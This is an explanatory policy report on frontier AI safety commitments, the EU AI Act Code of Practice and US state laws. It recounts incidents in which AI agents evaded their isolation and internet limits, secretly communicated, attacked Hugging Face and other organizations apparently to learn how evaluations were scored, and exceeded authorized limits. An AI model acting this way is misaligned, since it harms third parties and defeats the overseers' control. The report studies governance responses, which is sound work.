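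OpenAI's first pauses came in August, while it was evaluating Astra. On August 7 it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a training method that rewards successful attempts) for models it was preparing to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

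OpenAI had promised extra protections for a Critical model still in development, and that commitment did apply here. Before formally rating Astra Critical, OpenAI stopped work that lacked those protections, which was consistent with the promise. But its framework was vague about the protections, so OpenAI was also deciding what its promise required.

A wider pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government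 websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

The public learned of these pauses from OpenAI. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a training run has stopped or whether the pause covered all of the company's models. OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough to end the pauses.

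Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI probably gave up more with this decision than with its others, since it dropped a new product weeks before launch. It is less clear that a promise required this, because OpenAI's framework has no threshold for a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. The framework does treat harmful actions by a model as a reason for stronger safeguards, so the decision fits the framework's purpose. The decision would also have made sense for a company without a framework, because few customers want to give their files and passwords to an agent that ignores its instructions.

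### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16.

METR investigated and reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

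When this happened, OpenAI was keeping its White House commitment to test for hacking ability. That commitment doesn't specify how to contain the tests, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, which would have triggered its framework's strongest protections. The attack was a serious failure of containment, but it's hard to identify a specific voluntary promise that it broke. The companies wrote their promises largely to stop outsiders from stealing or misusing a model, and here the harm came from OpenAI's own test.

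Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, or at least before OpenAI had connected it to its agents. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not that the attack came from a developer's evaluation. The public needed OpenAI to examine its own records and admit that. OpenAI did, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, also published reports. The public got a much fuller account than a company statement alone would have given, though only after the damage.

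Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On July 30 it announced that three of its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The relevant White House promise was to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It has no deadline, so a company can take months to report an incident without clearly breaking it. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, though these break-ins may not have met the state's definition of one.

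Anthropic also responded with restrictions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's first long pause, these restrictions came after break-ins were discovered, although the early frameworks were supposed to trigger a pause before a model could do such damage.

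### Which promises last, and why

Developers have the best record on promises that take little effort to keep and are easy to check. A company can write a framework in a few months, and journalists will notice if it doesn't. Promises about procedure have also lasted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and update the policy regularly, and later versions through 2.2 kept such requirements. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic documented a role like an executive risk officer.

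Developers have a worse record on promises that limit their freedom to act. Few of the White House signatories could show that they shared private information with the government, and the four leading American developers have loosened their promises to pause. The pauses of 2026 don't reverse this pattern, because managers at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work when they judged it necessary and were free to decide how much to stop and for how long. That may have worked well in 2026, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what either company will do next time.

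No public case separates commitment from commercial interest. Such a case would involve a company keeping an expensive promise when breaking it would probably have gone unnoticed. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive, but releasing it would have risked another public incident during a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Mythos doesn't qualify either, because Anthropic had made no clear promise to withhold it. If a company quietly kept an expensive promise, the case might never become public, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that companies act only in their own interest.

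The clearest counterevidence is that Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in February 2026, as keeping it came to require greater sacrifices. But commercial interest and the company's safety argument against pausing unilaterally would each have led to that decision.

Better records would make it easier to check whether companies kept their more ordinary promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it and what they would not have done without it.

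## What does EU law require, and what does signing its code of practice change?

European Union law now requires much of what developers promised in their safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires the companies with the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states each duty in only a sentence or two. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a much longer document that companies can choose whether to sign.

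### Duties under the AI Act

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every provider of such a model has four main duties, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and hand this over if the authorities ask
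- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own legal duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, but not the other documents it makes them prepare. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to give information to developers who build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

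Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include trying to make it do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. They must also keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

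Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, whether outsiders must take part in the evaluations, or how many days count as undue delay. It also doesn't require the provider to publish its results.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). These include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The extension matters less with each new release, since the most dangerous models are usually the newest.

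### Which models pose systemic risk

A model falls into the stricter tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company that knows it is developing such a model must notify the Commission. According to EY (2025), the company can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

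The Commission can also designate a model, even one that nobody has notified it about, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists some of the criteria, such as the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. For example, if millions of people let a small distilled model control their computers, the Commission would have good grounds to designate it, even if its training took far less than 10^25 operations.

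The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold through secondary legislation, so the EU doesn't have to reopen the whole law when training methods improve. This partly addresses the complaint that fixed compute thresholds go out of date, but only if the Commission uses the power.

### The legal effect of signing

Companies that sign the Code of Practice may rely on it as evidence that they have met their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

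Following the Code is still weaker evidence of compliance than following a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard that will eventually take over the Code's role. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with whatever the standard covers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had broken the law even if it followed the Code.

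A developer that signs the Code knows in advance what the AI Office will look for. The European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Meta, which didn't sign, has to devise its own way to show compliance, without knowing whether the AI Office will accept it.

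Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory that ignores part of it hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the fines are for breaching the Act's duties. But it can no longer point to the Code as evidence of compliance on that point, and it will have to explain to the AI Office why its own approach was good enough.

### The Safety and Security chapter

Independent experts drafted the Code, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the chairs. It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and its ten commitments cover a model from training to retirement.

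For example, suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer whose model broke into a replica of a hospital network, has signed the code of practice and that its model is above the threshold.

Larkfield must have an approved safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards that each tier requires, and estimate when Larkfield will reach the next tier. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over the decision to release a model. Larkfield must reassess the framework at least once a year, including any failures to follow it.

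**Risk acceptance.** Larkfield must consider four risks for any model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

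If the risk isn't acceptable, Larkfield can't go ahead, even if a rival plans to release next week. It must add safeguards, assess the risks again, and restrict or withhold the model as necessary. This rule covers development as well as release, so a company can't keep training a model whose risks it has found unacceptable and promise to fix it later.

The weakness is that Larkfield sets the tiers itself and could make them so loose that a model able to break into hospitals counts as acceptable. But it has to justify them to a regulator that also sees the other signatories' frameworks, and its framework has to be state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond industry best practice. Tiers much looser than everyone else's would therefore be hard to defend.

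**Evaluation.** Larkfield's testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against the model performing below its abilities because it detects that it is being tested. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is useful because competing companies tend to cut testing short.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model can't score higher than the older one on relevant quick tests, apart from trivial gains, and Larkfield must have no reason to expect new dangers. Larkfield must also know the older model thoroughly, which in practice means that the model is its own or that it has the weights and all the other necessary information.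 *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives Anthropic's Claude models as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest of the three, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little extra work to do on those two. The exception wouldn't cover cyberattacks for a model that is better at hacking than any earlier one, since it would score higher than its predecessors.

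The second exception applies when a company can't find a qualified outside evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Larkfield waits until the model is finished, the call and the tests could together take eight weeks, so it has a strong reason to look for evaluators during training. The exception could become a loophole if qualified evaluators stay scarce, but a company that uses it must justify doing so in its report to the AI Office.

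After release, Larkfield must give suitable outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

By the day of release, Larkfield must send the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report covers every relevant evaluation result and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can check whether a reassuring score came from a good test. Larkfield must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

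The AI Office doesn't approve the report before the model goes on sale, so the Code is not a licensing system. Officials may first read about a dangerous model on the day customers start using it. The Office may also let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late, if an interim version arrives on time.

**Security.** Larkfield must protect the model against insiders and outside criminals. The chapter describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Its definition of insiders includes senior managers, disgruntled employees and AI models that try to steal their own weights. A company must also protect against any other attackers it expects, but the Code doesn't expressly require a defense against the best state hackers.

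The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Larkfield must publish summaries of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. California's SB 53 is stricter on this point because it requires publication regardless of need.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The chapter also sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay", which run from when a company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

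| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

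OpenAI found on July 20, 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. If the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, as it presumably does, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by July 25, a month before the detailed public accounts appeared. The deadline for Anthropic's break-ins is harder to judge, because the five days begin only when a company becomes aware of its model's part in an incident. Anthropic could have met the deadline months after the first break-in if it hadn't noticed earlier. To limit such delays, the chapter requires companies to look for incidents, for example in police reports, news stories and research papers.

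### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, on August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28. Its list in September 2026, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 21 names:

- **Frontier and other large developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
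- **Other signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

Eight small organisations had left the list since April and one had joined. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change makes little difference to the safety chapter.

xAI signed only that chapter. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The company complained publicly in 2025 that the Code's copyright provisions were an overreach and that parts of the Code would harm innovation.

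Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three of China's leading developers, are not listed as signatories either. These companies must still follow the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

### How company frameworks compare with the Code

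The Code uses much the same basic method as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: capability tiers, tests and safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would still shift companies toward safer practices. Company frameworks published by late 2025 fell short of the Code in several places.

Stelling and colleagues gave the companies low scores on specifying how much risk is acceptable, which is central to the Code. A company that hasn't said what risk it would accept can hardly justify its criteria to the AI Office.

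OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks left out harmful manipulation, which the Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine. xAI's framework listed no condition for halting development, although the chapter xAI signed requires a halt when risks are unacceptable.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises depend partly on what competitors do, but the Code has no clause that ties acceptable risk to competitors' behavior. A signatory might argue that its model adds little risk because attackers can already use a rival's, but it would still have to persuade the AI Office that the risk from its own model was acceptable. The Code does make one concession of this kind, which is that a company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would gain little.

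The Code also covers how companies allocate responsibility for risk. It presumes a company has done this properly if, among other things, one top executive monitors risk and doesn't also run research or products. Only Anthropic had documented a role like this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28, says this part of the Code most needs clarification and offers companies a detailed checklist for it.

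These gaps don't prove that any signatory is breaking the Code, because companies can meet it through other documents, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, July 31). This is a self-assessment, but it gives the AI Office specific claims to check.

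Signing the code doesn't guarantee that the public will see a developer's framework. Mistral has signed, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. If Mistral has a systemic-risk model, it must give its framework to the AI Office, but the public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to deal with the risk.

### Enforcement since August 2, 2026

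The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, though losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

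The Commission calls informal technical discussions its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use its enforcement powers when discussions aren't enough. The AI Office held such discussions throughout the year before enforcement began and intends to continue them.

On August 24, the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. On September 1, the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received the requests, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)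 reported.

One set of requests was about safety and covered how companies protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The other was about copyright and went to companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, gave more detail in October. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about twenty. The AI Office had also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name.

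These requests are an early step and don't imply wrongdoing, but a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anonymous reports from employees could be especially useful, because the AI Office otherwise depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

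Virkkunen has also hinted at a tougher line than the Code's. In Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she acknowledged that companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. The Code allows the company to release such a system if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI argued roughly this when it released Astra. The AI Office will have to decide how closely to examine such judgments, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months will determine whether developers take the Code seriously.

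### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta objects that the Code adds obligations the legislature never passed, and the objection has some merit. Article 55 requires evaluations, but it doesn't require outsiders to run them. It also contains no five-day deadline, no requirement to forecast future capabilities and no rules about which executive should monitor risk. A company may reasonably question how much the legislature's wording matters if experts can add all of this in a supposedly voluntary document.

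The main reply is that no company has to sign the Code, and one that finds it excessive can meet the Act's duties in its own way. The Act's wording is also so broad that someone has to fill in details, such as which risks are acceptable under the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and how many days a company has under the duty to report without undue delay. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs say they drafted it under "challenging legal constraints" and with feedback from the companies. They still consider it the best framework of its kind in the world.

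The reply is more convincing for the incident deadlines, which are a natural reading of the Act, than for the rules on executives, which are harder to derive from it. Refusing to sign also may not free a company from the Code as fully as the reply suggests. The Commission judges whether a non-signatory's alternative is adequate, and the Code is the obvious benchmark. The August requests included questions about independent evaluators, which the Code requires but Article 55 doesn't. If any of those requests went to non-signatories, the AI Office has already started to treat part of the Code as the normal way to comply.

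A developer that hasn't signed the code may still argue that its own method works as well as the code's. Meta, for example, could try to show that a well-resourced internal team finds as many dangers as an outside one would, and the AI Office would have to consider its evidence.

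## What do American state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. None of the three laws lists tests that a model must undergo. A much stricter bill failed in California in 2024, before these laws passed.

### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they had a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to test the model for safety before releasing it, The Hill reported.

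The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable to some degree (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). CSIS found that the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite opposition from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for the most basic tasks, regardless of how people used them. Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety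 bill* adds that he cited the burden on companies and California's lead in AI.

A model that summarizes hotel reviews poses less danger than one that runs a power station, so the objection about use has some merit. But the same model can do both, and its developer can't know during training how customers will use it.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest models, but exactly a year after vetoing it he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies, so the burden on industry probably mattered more to him than the danger from small models.

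Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field, but legislators weakened the bill before it passed, partly by dropping the requirement to hire outside evaluators. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes two rounds of weakening between August 29 and September 5, after discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener told the Public Press he couldn't recall many of the details.

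### Duties under SB 53

The text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains no effective date. National Law Review gives the date as January 1, 2026, which is when California laws signed the previous autumn usually take effect.

Whatever its revenue, a company that has started training a model above the 10^26 threshold must:

- publish a basic report by the day it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions
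- report critical safety incidents to the state
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models
- tell its safety staff about their rights as whistleblowers, and not retaliate against them for using those rights.

A company above the $500 million revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. It must summarize its risk assessments in the report on each model. It must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

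The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it deals with a model that gets around human oversight. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them.

These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If the worst a model could plausibly do is cause $300 million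 in damage to a hospital chain, the developer's framework doesn't have to address that risk.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline applies to four kinds of critical safety incident:

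- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

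The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit easily under any of these. No injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest, because the agents evaded their isolation and communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just found a gap in its defenses, and that catastrophic risk materially increased. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The EU's Code of Practice does include serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that companies must report.

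OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap in August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that such rules could also burden smaller competitors.

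SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

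SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework, so an employee who sees a violation can now report it as illegal. Employees outside the safety teams can also report it under the state's general whistleblower law.

### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

Larkfield, the fictional developer, promises in its framework to run a second round of tests after a worrying result, and SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. Suppose it gets such a result and releases the model without running the second round.

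On the day of release, Larkfield has to publish a report summarizing the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If Larkfield admits in the report that it skipped the tests, it gives the attorney general evidence of the violation. If it claims that it ran them, the false statement is a second violation. If it leaves the subject out, the report may not comply with the law. An employee who knows what happened can also go to the attorney general.

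The attorney general then sues. The state has to prove that Larkfield promised the tests in its framework and didn't run them, but not that the model was dangerous or that anyone suffered harm, which would be much harder. Larkfield can defend a misleading statement by showing that the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, but SB 53 contains no such defense for breaking a framework.

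The court sets the penalty according to the violation's severity. If it finds that Larkfield broke its framework and then lied about it once, the maximum is $2 million. A company with $600 million in annual revenue takes in about $100 million in two months, so releasing two months early could easily be worth more than the fine. SB 53 also doesn't let the attorney general take the model off the market, a power the European Commission has. Larkfield might worry more about losing customers or being sued under other laws.

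Now suppose that Larkfield rewrites its framework before the release and deletes the second round of tests. This is a material modification, so it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get approval, give advance notice, wait before acting on the change or replace the tests with something equally safe. The justification could be that a rival is about to release a similar model. But it can't be materially misleading, so Larkfield can't claim that the tests were technically impossible if the real reason was the rival.

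The statute is less clear about timing. Larkfield might revise the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the revision four weeks later. The 30-day rule, read literally, seems to allow this. The attorney general could argue that a developer must comply with its published framework, which on Tuesday still included the commitment to run the tests. A careful company would therefore publish the revision before the release. Larkfield must also follow its own rules for making changes. If its framework requires the board to approve revisions, making one without that approval would itself be a violation.

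SB 53 therefore prevents a company from quietly ignoring a promise, but lets it withdraw the promise publicly. This is an improvement on a purely voluntary commitment, since no law required xAI to explain why it dropped the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. However, SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

A framework is harder to enforce when its wording is unclear, as a February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed. This coding model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

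OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on approximate ones.

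Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

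The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No official action on this allegation appears to have become public since.

If the case reached court, the judge would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI didn't need the safeguards if its own reading is correct. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI broke the law even if it sincerely believed otherwise, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. If the clarification changed what the framework required, rather than just explaining it, OpenAI may have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change.

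The company knows best what its framework was supposed to mean, but it also benefits most from a lenient reading. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to resolve ambiguities before a release, or by telling courts to interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, but SB 53 does neither.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organizations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas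 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, that the attack was entirely foreseeable, and that the company misled the public. His legal claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

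It is unclear whether the lawsuit also relies on SB 53. The attorney general can use both SB 53 and the broader claims, because SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws in place. The broader claims help the state because it doesn't have to identify a specific promise in OpenAI's framework that the company broke. If the state wins on those claims, a developer could be liable for testing its models unsafely even when it followed its own framework.

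Newsom has also moved closer to the idea of an AI "kill switch," which he rejected in 2024. CBS News reported that he signed an executive order calling for research into one for rogue AI agents, along with two bills intended to strengthen safeguards.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

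The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law. They define large developers by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by compute. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

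The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives an effective date of January 1, 2027, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027.

New York's law goes further than California's in a few ways. Companies' frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. But the law defines an incident the same way California's does, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

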